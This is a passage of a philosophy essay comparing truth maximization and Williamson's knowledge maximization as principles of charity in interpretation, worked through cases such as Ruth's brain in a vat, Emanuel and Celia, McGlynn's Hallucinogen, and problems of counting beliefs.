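Williamson's example is harder because the brain has been in the vat for only a few months. Suppose that surgeons removed Ruth's brain while she slept and connected it to a computer without her noticing. Three months later she thinks, "There is a tree outside my window," but she has no window and there is no tree. She learned the word "tree" from real trees, and it would be very odd if its meaning had changed overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* reports that even according to externalism, the view that a person's surroundings help to determine what they think, Ruth's thoughts would keep their contents for some time. Her thought "I have hands" would therefore be false. Truth maximization seems to imply the opposite, since she would have many more true beliefs about her present circumstances if "tree"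 and "hand" now referred to parts of the program.

The best reply is that we should look at more than Ruth's present circumstances. She still knows that trees grow from seeds and that her parents had a cherry tree, and these beliefs would be false if "tree" meant part of a program. Suppose she made 950 true judgements about trees before the operation and has made 50 since, all of the kind "There is a tree outside."

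| If Ruth's word "tree" stands for | True before the operation | True since | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| trees throughout | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| parts of the program throughout | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| trees until the operation, parts of the program since | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Interpreting Ruth as meaning trees makes far more of her judgements true than interpreting her as meaning parts of the program, so a truth maximizer can agree that she is deluded. But the last interpretation makes even more of them true, and it is wrong. To exclude it, the truth maximizer must again appeal to simplicity and penalize a change of meaning. If the penalty equals 500 false judgements, Ruth means trees for now, and will come to mean parts of the program after about 500 judgements in the vat. This is not a bad result, since many externalists think that a long enough stay would change what she means.

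The date of the change is a problem, though. Once a change is justified, the interpretation with the most true beliefs puts it on the day of the operation. What Ruth was thinking on her first morning in the vat would then depend on how many more years she spent there. We could avoid this by interpreting her at each moment using only her history up to that moment. But the resulting account of her whole life would no longer have the highest share of true beliefs.

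Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, instead sets aside what happens in the vat as abnormal and asks how well a brain with these habits of thought would do if it had a body and working eyes. It would then apply the word "tree" to trees, so the word refers to trees, and the brain in the vat is mistaken. Siantonas's own standard is knowledge, but a truth maximizer could borrow the idea and count the beliefs that would be true in normal conditions. I think this gives the right verdict on Ruth. It also means giving up the claim that massive error is impossible, because a person whose beliefs would mostly be true in normal conditions can be wrong about nearly everything in their actual conditions.

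Another response is that we know enough about medical technology to be sure that nobody has done this to us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Putnam, have answered the sceptic this way, while others think the recent case is as much of a threat as the lifelong one. But that dispute is about whether we know that we are not in Ruth's position, and a constitutive principle has to give the right result for Ruth even if there will never be anyone like her.

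### Names that refer to whatever fits

Truth maximization also has problems with much more ordinary cases, which philosophers had found by the early 1970s while discussing the description theory of names. On this theory, a name refers to whatever fits most of what speakers believe about its bearer. Wilson's rule, which picked out Verdi despite the mistake about where he died, worked this way. In Wilson's own example, which Siantonas recounts, a man called Charles makes five statements about Caesar. Four are true of Julius Caesar, and the fifth, that he was married to Boudica, is true only of someone else. Wilson then treated the name as a description, roughly "the one individual of whom most of these things are true".

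A description theory of this kind applies truth maximization to one name at a time. If the meanings of all Charles's other words are held fixed and only the reference of "Caesar" varies, each description that a candidate fits makes one of Charles's statements true. The candidate that fits most of the descriptions therefore also gives Charles the highest share of true statements. Here that candidate is Julius Caesar, who fits four of the five descriptions, while Boudica's husband fits one.

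Charles's score doesn't depend on how he came by his statements. Siantonas observes that Charles would score just as well if he had memorized eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and by luck forgotten most of the false ones.

Saul Kripke's best-known objection, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), relies on this indifference. Many people have heard only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an unknown man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. Since the one thing these people believe about Gödel is true of Schmidt instead, a description theory implies that they are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel", and that what they say is true. Kripke thought this plainly wrong, because they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him. He also gave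 a real example. Most people who have heard of Giuseppe Peano know him as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but that doesn't make "Peano" refer to Dedekind.

Kripke proposed instead that somebody gives a thing its name and other speakers pass the name on, "from link to link". A speaker's "Gödel" refers to Gödel because this chain of speakers leads back to him, even if everything the speaker believes about him is false.

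Putnam's Twin Earth example raises the same difficulty for words such as "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Oscar who does not know that water is H₂O. On a distant planet, the lakes are filled with a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Putnam held that Oscar's word is true of water and not of XYZ. But Oscar's beliefs about the liquid in front of him on Earth come out equally true whether his "water" means H₂O or any liquid of that appearance. Now suppose that someone flies him to the other planet in his sleep, and he points to a glass of XYZ and says "That is water." This is true on the broader interpretation and false on the other, as it would be for every other glass of XYZ he called water. Perhaps Oscar also believes that water is a single kind of stuff, which would be false on the broader interpretation, but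 this is only one belief, and his beliefs about glasses of XYZ could outnumber it.

These cases are counterexamples to a special case of truth maximization and need not refute the general principle. The general principle covers everything the subject believes, so an interpretation that makes some beliefs false may make others true. A defender can also include the beliefs of the whole community. Gödel's friends and colleagues had thousands of true beliefs about where he lived and what he ate, and these would all be false of Schmidt. This deals with the case as Kripke told it. But if, after several centuries, people had forgotten everything about Gödel except the story of the theorem, all their remaining beliefs would fit Schmidt, and the name would come to refer to him without anybody having decided to use it differently. Counting the beliefs of the dead would prevent this, but only for names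 whose bearers had well-informed friends.

A defender may also say that speakers believe Gödel is the man from whom the name has come down to them. This is true of Gödel and false of Schmidt, so if the belief is given enough weight, the name will be correctly interpreted as referring to Gödel. Many speakers probably do believe something like this, but a child who picks up the name at school may have no opinion about where it came from and still be talking about Gödel.

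## Charity as knowledge

The child who picks up Gödel's name at school can use it to learn about Gödel. If her teacher knows that he was born in Brno and tells her so, she knows it too. She can't learn anything about Schmidt this way. Williamson thought that such links matter for reference because people get knowledge through them, and he based a principle of charity on this idea. According to his principle, knowledge maximization, the correct interpretation of a subject is the one on which the greatest number of the subject's judgements, spoken or unspoken, are knowledge.

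Only truths can be known, so knowledge maximization also favours true beliefs, but only those the subject acquired in a suitable way, which excludes lucky guesses. Williamson, like Lewis, meant his principle to be constitutive and applied it to a subject's whole system of thoughts rather than to one concept at a time. He did not share Lewis's hope of reducing facts about belief and meaning to physical facts. His principle could not provide such a reduction on its own, because knowledge is itself a state with a content, and anyone attempting the reduction would first have to say in physical terms when a person knows something.

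### From a footnote to a chapter

Williamson first made the proposal in a footnote to a 1996 paper on assertion and repeated it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). McGlynn (2012) points out in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* that Williamson's reasons changed over the years and at first concerned language. Lewis had argued that a population speaks a particular language because its members follow a convention of being truthful in it. Williamson tentatively suggested that the convention is instead to say what one knows. If speakers mostly follow such a convention, an interpreter has some reason to treat what they say as knowledge. McGlynn complains that Williamson never spelled this argument out.

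Williamson no longer mentions conventions in his 2004 paper on scepticism or in chapter 8 of *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). There he argues against what he calls judgement scepticism, the view that we systematically misapply everyday concepts such as *mountain*, *person* or *belief*. The philosopher Terry Horgan, for example, denies that there are mountains. A judgement sceptic may say that there are only complicated microscopic events, which it is useful for human brains to classify as mountains, and may challenge us to show that our evidence favours the existence of mountains over this alternative.

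Williamson thought that the judgement sceptic was harder to dismiss than the brain in a vat, which many people consider too far-fetched to worry about. Siantonas explains that other cultures divide up the landscape differently, and aliens might divide it up in stranger ways still, so a community that habitually gets such things wrong may not be a remote possibility. To maintain that ours is not such a community, we need a reason that doesn't simply favour ourselves. Williamson concluded that we need "a quite general tendency for beliefs to be true", everyone's as well as our own. A constitutive principle about knowledge would provide one, since beliefs would then tend by their nature to be knowledge, and therefore to be true.

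### Emanuel looks at a stranger

Williamson's main argument for basing charity on knowledge, rather than on truth as Davidson did, rests on an example. Emanuel is wrongly confident that he can read people's characters and life histories in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, who is standing a few feet away, and judges that she grew up on a farm, trained as a dentist, fell out with her brother, and much else. None of this is true of Celia, but by coincidence it is all true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never seen or heard of. When he thinks "She trained as a dentist," is he thinking about Celia or Elsie?

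He is plainly thinking about Celia. To compare the two principles, suppose that he makes 40 judgements about the woman's life and three about what he can see, such as that she is standing in front of him and has dark hair. Suppose also that the three judgements about what he can see are false of Elsie.

| If "she" stands for | Judgements about what he sees | Judgements about her life | True | Known |
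|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | 3 true, and he knows them | 40 false | 3 | 3 |
| Elsie | 3 false | 40 true by luck | 40 | 0 |

Truth maximization favours Elsie, because 40 of Emanuel's beliefs would be true if they were about her and only 3 if they were about Celia. Williamson called this "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad." Knowledge maximization favours Celia, because the 3 beliefs true of her would be knowledge. Emanuel has no means of finding out anything about Elsie, so none of the 40 beliefs would be knowledge even if he were thinking about her. More lucky guesses would add to the number of his beliefs that are true of Elsie, but they still wouldn't be knowledge.

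McGlynn wonders how much a single case can show if interpretation concerns the whole system of a person's thoughts. Emanuel uses the word "she" every day, and perhaps the interpreter must first find a general rule for it, for instance that it stands for whichever woman Emanuel is attending to. The rule that works best over thousands of uses need not work best for each one. A truth maximizer could use this point in reply, since hardly any rule that worked well for Emanuel's other uses would make "she" stand for Elsie today. McGlynn sets the matter aside because the reply would weaken his own counterexamples to Williamson just as much. Williamson seems to have thought that one case can at least show which interpretation a principle favours provisionally, before the interpreter considers everything else.

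### Which causes matter

A simpler explanation of why Emanuel is thinking about Celia is that light from her face reaches his eyes and causes his judgements, whereas Elsie has no effect on him. Williamson agreed that this causal link is important but thought it could not be the full explanation, because most causes of a thought are not what the thought is about. Siantonas gives the example of a computer that displays a photograph of an Alpine valley. The glaciers that carved the valley and the liquid crystal in the screen both helped to cause what you think when you see the picture, but your thoughts will naturally be about the valley.

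Siantonas also adapts the Emanuel case to make the same point. Suppose the woman who happens to fit the life story was once a nurse and helped at an operation that reshaped the face Emanuel is looking at. She is then among the causes of his guesses, but he still isn't thinking about her. A purely causal theory can add that the connection must be of the right kind for reference, "whatever that is", as Williamson put it. It also has trouble with numbers, which we seem to think about although they don't cause anything.

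Williamson suggested that, roughly, a causal connection to an object serves as a channel for reference to it if and only if we can acquire knowledge about the object through that connection. By looking at Celia, Emanuel can learn the colour of her eyes, but he can't learn much about the nurse, even though she played a part in how Celia looks. The idea also extends to things that have no effect on us, such as numbers, since we can acquire knowledge of them by calculating. Siantonas adds the example of the next child who will be born into the British line of succession. This child cannot yet have caused any of our thoughts, but we already know that it will rank ahead of its royal parent's younger siblings.

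Williamson tested his principle on a harder version of the case. Suppose Elsie is an old friend of Emanuel's, and he already knows that every detail of the life story is true of her. He looks at Celia and makes the same 40 guesses from her face. If "she" stood for Elsie, each guess would match something he knows, so knowledge maximization now seems to favour the wrong woman. Williamson replied that the guesses don't express Emanuel's knowledge about Elsie because they aren't causally based on it. The scores are therefore again 3 for Celia and 0 for Elsie.

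McGlynn suspects that facts about causes now explain the reference on their own. But a theory of knowledge can also appeal to the basis of a judgement. A doctor might know from a blood test that a patient has malaria, but ignore the test and diagnose malaria by tossing a coin. We would not say that her diagnosis expresses what she knows. Williamson can reasonably say that causes matter here because they matter to knowledge. McGlynn needs a case in which the causal link fixes the reference and there is no knowledge at all, and he tries to provide one.

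### Maximizing knowledge or minimizing ignorance

On the correct interpretation, Emanuel makes 40 false judgements about Celia. Williamson's principle of charity doesn't count these judgements against that interpretation. According to Siantonas, Williamson held that we should expect people to be ignorant of a great deal, and that the interpreter's task is to maximize knowledge, not to minimize ignorance.

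Two interpretations of Emanuel show the difference. On one, he judges that the woman in front of him is a dentist who grew up on a farm. On the other, he is just daydreaming about her, and his only judgements are the three about what he can see. He has three pieces of knowledge on each interpretation. An interpreter who wanted to minimize ignorant judgements would have to choose the daydream, and by the same reasoning she would never attribute to people any opinion that falls short of knowledge. She would do best of all by interpreting Emanuel as making no judgements, because then he would have no ignorant ones.

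Knowledge maximization avoids this absurdity, but it doesn't yet favour the false judgements over the daydream, because both interpretations ascribe the same amount of knowledge. Siantonas thinks Williamson left a gap here. People's ignorance of many things might only mean that they have no opinion about them. It doesn't explain why an interpreter should ever ascribe a false belief, or one that is true by luck, when she could ascribe no belief without any loss of knowledge.

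Siantonas fills the gap with two assumptions. The first is that the interpreter does not choose which of a person's states are beliefs. She only assigns contents to them, so she can't turn Emanuel's judgements into daydreams. The second is that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that recur. Suppose Tom asserts that all bloofs are verns, that all verns are miggles, and that some bloofs are not miggles. Whatever the three unfamiliar words mean, at least one of his assertions is false as long as each word means the same throughout. Real cases are usually less stark. Emanuel's concept of a dentist appears in many things he knows, such as that his own dentist works on Saturdays. The interpreter can't give the concept a new content to rescue today's guess without crediting him with less knowledge elsewhere.

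### True sentences and true beliefs

Al-Khalfa (2025), in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, argues that the Emanuel case doesn't favour knowledge over every principle about true belief. Al-Khalfa takes people's beliefs and knowledge as given and asks only what their words refer to. Emanuel has no beliefs about Elsie, so if "she" referred to Elsie, his sentence "She trained as a dentist" would be true but would not express anything he believes.

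Several principles about truth now give different results. If we want as many of Emanuel's *sentences* as possible to be true, Elsie wins by 40 to 3, as before. She also wins if we want his sentences to express as few false beliefs as possible, because on that assignment they don't express beliefs about either woman. But if we want them to express as many true beliefs as possible, Celia wins by 3 to 0. Knowledge maximization gives the same result, for much the same reason.

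To separate the two principles in this setting, we would need a different example, in which one assignment makes a person's sentences express many true beliefs that are not knowledge, and another makes them express fewer beliefs, all of which are knowledge. We could then ask which assignment seems correct. Al-Khalfa describes the form of such a case but doesn't pursue it, on the grounds that both principles fail anyway because of problems about what to count.

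Williamson has a good reply as far as thoughts are concerned. He wanted to explain what makes Emanuel's thoughts about Celia rather than Elsie, and someone who begins with the fact that Emanuel has no beliefs about Elsie has assumed what needs explaining. An interpreter who doesn't yet know whom Emanuel is thinking about has to choose between giving him 40 true beliefs about Elsie and giving him three about Celia, and a truth maximizer must prefer the first. Al-Khalfa's point does hold for a more modest theory that explains the meanings of words by what speakers already believe. For such a theory, the case gives no reason to prefer knowledge to true belief.

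### A reflection and a drug

In McGlynn's first case, Emanuel sees Celia in a mirror without realizing it, and he falsely judges "She is standing in front of me." He also makes his usual guesses about her life. McGlynn stipulates that Emanuel makes no other judgements, so he knows nothing about Celia or Elsie. Yet it seems clear that he is thinking about Celia. If the causal link determines whom he is thinking about here without any knowledge, perhaps it did so in the original case as well.

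McGlynn admits that the stipulation is questionable. It is hard to look at someone for several seconds without noticing whether her hair is dark, and Emanuel could know the colour of her hair from a reflection. The mirror case therefore creates a difficulty for anyone who counts only the knowledge a person actually has. It does not undermine Williamson's claim about channels, since people often acquire knowledge from mirrors.

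McGlynn's other case, Hallucinogen, does threaten that claim. Jane is taking part in a trial of a powerful drug. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only Helen is really there, and Helen looks no more real to her than the others. Although Jane knows that the drug causes hallucinations, she keeps her attention on Helen and makes a series of correct judgements about her, such as "She is freckled" and "She has green eyes."

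McGlynn thinks that Jane is referring to Helen, but that none of her judgements are knowledge, because she knows she can't trust her eyes while she is in the cubicle and because she could easily have gone wrong. Many philosophers hold that a belief is knowledge only if it is *safe*, which McGlynn defines as follows: in every nearby possible situation in which the person forms a relevantly similar belief on a relevantly similar basis, that belief is true. Since the definition covers similar beliefs as well as the same one, a belief that couldn't have been false can still be unsafe. If you guess that 78 and 96 make 174, for example, you could easily have guessed 173 instead. In the same way, Jane could easily have turned her attention to one of the imaginary figures and judged that *she* had green eyes. That judgement would have been about nobody, so it would not have been true.

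Someone could defend Williamson by insisting that Jane does know that Helen has freckles. McGlynn compares her to the traveller in a familiar example from the theory of knowledge, who happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of barn façades. Philosophers who think that the traveller knows he has seen a barn may say the same about Jane. But this defence would be awkward for Williamson, because he has himself proposed a safety condition very like McGlynn's. The defence also doesn't address the warning that Jane received before she took the drug.

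If McGlynn is right, Jane's causal connection to Helen allows her to refer to Helen without giving her knowledge of Helen, so Williamson is wrong that a causal connection allows reference only if it gives knowledge. McGlynn accepts the other half of Williamson's "if and only if", that a causal connection gives us knowledge of an object only if it allows us to refer to it.

### Two identical sweets

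Williamson's best reply to Hallucinogen comes from his answer to an earlier objection by M. G. F. Martin. In *Reupholstering a discipline*, Martin (2009) imagined someone looking at two Dolly Mixtures, small British sweets, which are pink and exactly alike. She attends visually to both but singles out the left one in thought and thinks "That's pink." She can see that each is pink, so her thought would be knowledge whichever sweet it was about, and knowledge maximization doesn't favor either one. Martin held that her thought could still be about the left one.

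Williamson (2009), in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, begins by denying that the two sweets in Martin's example could be on a par in every way. If someone asked the thinker "Which one?", she would answer "The one on the left," and some difference in what is going on in her must explain this. Her answer would break the tie, since the thought "That's furthest to the left" is knowledge only if "that" refers to the left sweet. In Martin's example, however, nobody asks her, and she has no such thought.

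Williamson next appeals to naturalness, the idea that the relation between a word and what it stands for should not be arbitrary or gerrymandered. The situation in which someone asks "Which one?" begins in the same way as the situation in which nobody does. It would be strange if, at the start, her word "that" referred to the left sweet in one situation and the right sweet in the other. So the knowledge she would have had if someone had asked helps to fix what she is thinking about when nobody does.

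Williamson also sketches how this might work in the mind. It isn't enough that the colour of the left sweet causes her thought, because she might have noticed that both sweets are pink and inferred that this one is, in which case both colours would have contributed equally. Williamson is drawn to a picture on which she opens a temporary mental file when she starts to use "that". The file has a more direct causal connection to the left sweet than to the right one, so it is a potential channel for knowledge of the left one. "That" can refer to the left sweet even if no knowledge ever comes through the channel. Williamson allows that other accounts would also fit his principle, such as one on which "that" is short for "the one on the left". If no such account is true of her, he thinks it much more plausible that she has failed to refer to either sweet.

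Siantonas turns this reply into an explicit second clause, so that knowledge maximization has two parts:

1. The correct interpretation of a subject is the one that ascribes the most states of knowledge.
2. If several interpretations tie for the most, the correct one is whichever of them ascribes the most states of knowledge in the possible situations closest to the actual one.

The second clause gives the right answer about Jane, which is that she is thinking about Helen. Her judgements are not knowledge on any interpretation, so actual knowledge does not favour one interpretation over another. But if she had not taken the drug, or if it had worn off while she was looking at Helen, she would have known that Helen was freckled.

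### Is merely possible knowledge enough?

McGlynn saw that Williamson could extend his reply to Martin in this way, and he admits that he can't construct a counterexample to the result. But he objects that the extension weakens the principle until there is little left to dispute, since anyone can agree that people could come to know about the things they refer to. Siantonas sharpens the objection on McGlynn's behalf. Jane can't know anything about Helen without being able to think about her, so perhaps Jane's reference to Helen explains why Jane could come to know about her, and not the reverse.

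Siantonas accepts in reply that Emanuel could in principle learn about the nurse too. He might walk round the corner, meet her, and add what he saw to the mental file he had opened for Celia. But this would be a very odd way to think, and in any situation much like the actual one he would open a new file for her. Jane, by contrast, would keep using the same file if the drug wore off, and would start to gain knowledge of Helen. Her knowing about Helen is therefore a close possibility, while Emanuel's knowing about the nurse through Celia's file is a remote one. This difference helps to show which causal connections carry reference, and is more informative than saying that they must be of the right kind.

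Siantonas is less sure that the answer works in general. Suppose Jane takes a stronger drug that completely cuts off the visual part of her brain from her eyes. By chance, she hallucinates a freckled woman exactly where Helen is standing. Jane doesn't seem to be thinking about Helen in this case, because Helen has no influence on what she sees. But this drug could wear off too, and Jane would probably go on thinking "she" without noticing any change. If the possibility of knowledge is close in Hallucinogen, it is hard to see why it isn't equally close here. The obvious difference is that Helen causes Jane's experience in Hallucinogen but not in this case. Siantonas thinks Williamson still needs to explain, in terms of knowledge, why that difference matters.

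Another way out, which a referee suggested to McGlynn, is to consider types of causal connection instead of individual ones. Seeing someone is a type of connection through which people normally acquire knowledge, and Jane's connection to Helen is an abnormal instance of it. McGlynn has two misgivings. First, every causal connection belongs to many types, and we would have to say which is relevant without relying on what we already know about reference. Second, we would have to explain "normal" without saying that normal cases are those in which people acquire knowledge, since that would make the proposal empty.

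Siantonas thinks possible knowledge should do more than break ties. Beatrice lives in Europe at a time when nobody there has heard of Australian birds, and she accepts "All swans are white." She plausibly knows this if her word "swan" stands only for European swans, but her belief is false if it stands for all swans. So knowledge maximization favours the narrower meaning, and there is no tie for the second clause to break. Later she hears about black swans in Australia and at once says, "So not all swans are white." Now the broader meaning gives her more knowledge, but she seems to have found out that she was wrong rather than changed what she means by "swan".

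Counting all the knowledge that Beatrice has in her lifetime would give the right result for her, because she later learns so much about Australian swans. But it would give the wrong result for a woman who is exactly like the young Beatrice and dies before the first reports arrive. The narrower meaning gives this woman more knowledge over her whole life, so she and the young Beatrice would mean different things by "swan", although they use the word in the same way and would react to the same news in the same way. Truth maximization had a similar problem, since it made Ruth's thoughts on her first morning in the vat depend on how many more years she spent there. Siantonas therefore proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which a subject is *best disposed* to know, whether or not circumstances allow her to gain the knowledge. This treats both women alike, but it must rely on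 a distinction between normal and abnormal circumstances in every case, not only in unusual ones.

### Words that belong to everyone

Dohrn, in *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism*, raises a different objection to the principle. Many externalists, Williamson among them, hold that what a person's words mean depends partly on how other people use them. Dohrn argues that it would then be a coincidence if the correct interpretation of each person were also the one that attributed the most knowledge to that person.

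His example is Alfred, a mathematician in a community where "polygon" means any closed plane figure with straight sides. Alfred knows a great deal about polygons, including that triangles are polygons. Over the years everyone else comes to use the word only for figures with five or more sides, but Alfred doesn't notice and goes on saying "Triangles are polygons." Externalists would say that, after enough time, he has a false belief about polygons. But suppose he makes 200 judgements using the word, and 60 of them depend on counting triangles or four-sided figures as polygons. He may know all 200 things if his word keeps its old meaning, but at most 140 if it has the new one. Knowledge maximization therefore favours the old meaning. Dohrn notes that truth maximization does too.

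The argument doesn't depend on a change in the language. Tyler Burge, whose work helped to establish this kind of externalism, described a man who knows a lot about sofas but thinks broad, overstuffed armchairs are sofas. We say he is mistaken about what sofas are, but he would know more if we took his word "sofa" to cover both sofas and such armchairs.

One reply is that Alfred doesn't have the extra knowledge, because it depends on a false belief about how people use the word "polygon". Dohrn answers, following Burge, that people usually reason about things, not words. When Alfred proves something about triangles, none of his premises is about English. On the old meaning, he will have some false beliefs about what his neighbours mean, but these may be few compared with all the geometry he knows.

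Another reply is that knowledge ought to survive further information, and Alfred's would not. If someone showed him a recent dictionary, he would say, "So triangles are not polygons after all." Dohrn points out that the dictionary would not teach him anything new about triangles. He would take back what he said only because he wants to use the word as others do. If interpreting him meant only maximizing his knowledge, it would be hard to see why he should defer to others, since he might know more by keeping his own meaning.

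Perhaps Williamson should tell interpreters to maximize the knowledge of the whole community instead. Dohrn replies that a community's knowledge depends on what its members know, so giving Alfred back his old meaning would also increase the total. But this assumes that the interpreter may give one speaker a private meaning for a public word. Williamson would not allow that, since he holds that word meanings are determined "not individually but socially". If "polygon" must have the same meaning for everyone, the new meaning will give the community far more knowledge, because hundreds of other people know things that they express by saying "Triangles are not polygons."

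This seems to be Williamson's best answer, and it gives the externalist's verdict on Alfred. But the requirement that everyone share one meaning comes from a view about language, not from the principle that interpretation should maximize knowledge. Dohrn has shown that the principle needs this supplement, much as truth maximization needed a preference for simple contents.

### The sceptic about mountains

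McGlynn also doubts that knowledge maximization, even if correct, could do what Williamson wanted it for. Williamson had grouped together people with quite different arguments. Horgan thinks vagueness is a kind of incoherence, and that since the world can't be incoherent, it can't contain vague things such as mountains. Paul Churchland denies that people have beliefs and desires, because he thinks our everyday psychology is a failing theory that explains little and fits badly with the rest of science. Neither argues that we might be making a mistake like those of some other culture. McGlynn thinks their arguments need answers of their own, which no general claim that beliefs tend to be true will supply.

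This is clearest in Churchland's case, since a principle about what beliefs tend to be like can hardly persuade someone who thinks there are no beliefs. Williamson has more to say to Horgan. Suppose we could interpret "mountain" as referring to large raised parts of the earth's surface, whatever their ultimate nature. Mountaineers would then know a great deal about mountains, and knowledge maximization would favour this interpretation over one on which everything they say about mountains is false. But Horgan would object that a raised part of the earth's surface has no sharp boundary either, and we would have to examine his argument about vagueness to answer him.

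Another kind of sceptic argues that whole societies have been wrong about religion, morality and science, so we have no reason to expect our own opinions to be better. Williamson's principle is more relevant to this argument, but we want to be able to say that people in the past had mostly false theories about such matters. If the principle implied that the nature of belief rules this out, McGlynn thinks that would be a serious objection to the principle rather than a victory for common sense.

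Williamson appealed to naturalness to stop interpreters from crediting Stone Age people with knowledge of quantum mechanics. McGlynn replies that avoiding ascribing modern physics to them is different from ascribing the false theories they actually held. The recurring parts of thoughts can help here, as they did with Emanuel. Medieval astronomers believed that a crystalline sphere carries Mars around the earth. They also used their words for spheres, carrying and the earth to express countless things they knew about balls, carts and fields. An interpreter could make the theory true only by giving these words odd meanings, and she would then credit the astronomers with far less knowledge overall.

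So knowledge maximization can allow for widespread false theories, but the way it does so limits its use against the sceptic. Suppose a medieval astronomer makes 10,000 judgements. She knows 9,000 of them to be true, and these are about everyday things such as carts. The other 1,000 are about the heavens, and nearly all of them are false. Her beliefs as a whole show the tendency towards knowledge that Williamson wanted, but this does not protect her astronomy from error. A sceptic can therefore accept that most beliefs are knowledge and still ask whether our judgements about mountains are more like hers about carts or hers about crystalline spheres.

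## What is counted: sentences, beliefs and proportions

The astronomer's 10,000 judgements, Emanuel's 40 and Ruth's 950 are all invented figures. Nobody has counted a real person's judgements, and it isn't clear how anyone would begin. This matters because an instruction to maximize shared beliefs, true beliefs or knowledge is incomplete until we say what to count.

### Number and proportion

An interpreter who maximizes truth seeks the highest share of true beliefs, whereas one who follows Williamson's principle seeks the greatest number of known judgements. Suppose an interpreter has two alternatives to the original account of the astronomer. One leaves out her opinions about the heavens, and the other adds 3,000 judgements about the weather, of which she would know 1,000.

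| Interpretation | Judgements | Known | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Without the heavens | 9,000 | 9,000 | 100% |
| With the weather added | 13,000 | 10,000 | 77% |

An interpreter who wants the highest proportion of the beliefs she ascribes to be knowledge will leave out judgements about the heavens. She could do equally well by ascribing only the belief that the sun is bright. If she instead wants to ascribe as much knowledge as possible, she will add judgements about the weather, and has a reason to keep adding judgements as long as a few of them are knowledge.

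If the interpreter only assigns contents to a fixed stock of judgements, as Siantonas assumed, the number and the share of true judgements always favour the same interpretation, but they still support different conclusions. Suppose you have fifteen beliefs about Aristotle, seven of them true of one man and no more than six true of anyone else. Jackman points out that by Wilson's rule "Aristotle" refers to the first man, although most of your beliefs are false of him. He uses this distinction between having the most truths and having mostly truths against Davidson, whose arguments show at most that the majority of a person's beliefs must be true. Many interpretations might meet that condition, and the arguments give no reason to choose the one with the most truths.

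Williamson wanted to show that beliefs generally tend to be true, which is a claim about proportion, but he argued from a principle about number. The interpretation that gives someone the most knowledge could still make most of her judgements false, just as the best candidate for the referent of "Aristotle" fits fewer than half of your beliefs. So he also needs to assume that some available interpretation makes most of her judgements knowledge.

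### Beliefs with endless consequences

In Jackman's example, if you believe that John has exactly three dogs, you are also committed to his having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. Jackman concludes that nobody can count such commitments. If each of them is a belief, everyone has infinitely many beliefs. Treanor observes in *The Measure of Knowledge* (2013) that the count would then be the same for everyone, since all countable infinities are the same size, even though some people obviously know more than others.

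Suppose you believe that John has three dogs, but he has only two. Your false belief still implies endlessly many truths, such as that he has more than one dog, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. A truth maximizer who counted these consequences would have to welcome your mistake for the true beliefs it brings. A knowledge maximizer can avoid this by holding, as many philosophers do, that inference from a false belief does not yield knowledge. But if John does have three dogs and you know it, there is no end to what you know from this one fact.

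Proportions don't help either if someone has infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones, because the proportion that are true then depends on the order in which we list them. If we alternate true and false beliefs, the share of true ones approaches one half as the list gets longer, but if we list two true beliefs for every false one, it approaches two thirds. Both lists include every belief, so neither figure is *the* proportion of the person's beliefs that are true.

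Perhaps only some consequences of a belief are themselves beliefs, and people have finitely many. But the philosopher Michael Williams, whom Treanor quotes, asked whether someone who believes that her dog is in the garden also believes that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia, or whether the first belief includes the others. He compared counting beliefs to counting the drops of water in a bucket. Treanor suggests that holism may explain why the question has no answer. If believing one thing partly consists in believing many others, people have bodies of belief that don't divide into single items. This is awkward for Davidson, who relied on holism to show that we must agree on *most* matters. He had suggested replacing "maximize" with "optimize" because there are infinitely many sentences, and he later accepted that there is "no useful way to count beliefs".

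Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, proposes counting complete answers to the questions that matter in a given context. "How many dogs does John have?" is one question, so knowing the answer counts once. This seems a sensible way to compare two students before an exam, but as part of a constitutive principle it would bring back a problem with agreement maximization. Two interpreters with different interests might choose different questions and so reach different accounts of what the same person believes.

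### The man raking leaves

Al-Khalfa grants for the sake of argument that a speaker accepts a finite number of sentences and knows a finite number of facts, and then shows that counting still goes wrong. In the main example, adapted from Kripke, a speaker meets a butcher at the market who introduces himself as Jones. The next day she sees another man, Smith, raking leaves in the distance, takes him for Jones and thinks, "Jones is raking leaves." Her sentence is false if Jones is at home asleep, because "Jones" refers to the butcher.

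Only the reference of "Jones" is in question. The speaker knows that Jones is Jones, that Smith is Smith, that Smith is raking leaves and that Jones was at the market. When she thinks "this guy", she is looking at Smith. A sentence she accepts scores a point if its content is one of the four facts she knows.

| Sentence she accepts | If "Jones" refers to Jones | If "Jones" refers to Smith |
|---|---|---|
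| Jones is Jones | 1 | 1 |
| This guy is this guy | 1 | 1 |
| Jones is this guy | 0 | 1 |
| This guy is Jones | 0 | 1 |
| Jones is raking leaves | 0 | 1 |
| This guy is raking leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Jones was at the market | 1 | 0 |
| This guy was at the market | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

So if we maximize the number of sentences that express knowledge, "Jones" refers to Smith. We get this wrong interpretation because the speaker has confused the two men. For each thing she learns about Smith, she accepts two sentences, one with "this guy" and one with "Jones", and both express knowledge if both expressions refer to Smith.

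Counting more sentences makes the problem worse. Suppose a painter asks the speaker to memorize how Jones looks and moves, but the speaker spends the day watching Smith by mistake and learns three more facts about him. Each fact adds one point if "Jones" refers to Jones and two if it refers to Smith, so the totals are now 7 and 12. The more closely she observes Smith, the stronger the case that "Jones" refers to him. Al-Khalfa objects that a day's curiosity shouldn't be able to change what a name refers to.

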